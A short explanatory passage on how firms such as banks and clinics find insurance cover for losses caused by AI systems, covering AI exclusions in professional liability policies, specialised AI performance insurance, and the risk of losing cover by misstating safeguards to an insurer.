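A bank would look first to its professional liability policy, because general liability policies don't normally cover a customer's purely financial loss. AI exclusions are appearing in professional liability policies too. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an "absolute" exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies that applies to claims based on any actual or alleged use of AI. A clinic has to check both its malpractice and general liability policies.

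These exclusions depend on the cause of the loss, so under an absolute exclusion, a bank with an excellent detector has no more cover than a bank with none. Good test results are more useful for buying separate AI insurance. In 2025 the startup Armilla began offering policies, through insurers at Lloyd's of London, that cover certain losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. The insurer first assesses how well the system works, so a deployer needs to have measured its performance before any loss occurs.

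Whatever the firm tells an insurer about its safeguards has to be true. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy it had sold to an Illinois electronics company. Travelers alleged that the company had claimed to protect its systems with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, but had used it on only one of them. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. A bank could lose its cover in the same way if it tells its insurer that it screens every message but its detector reads only the first 512 tokens of each one.
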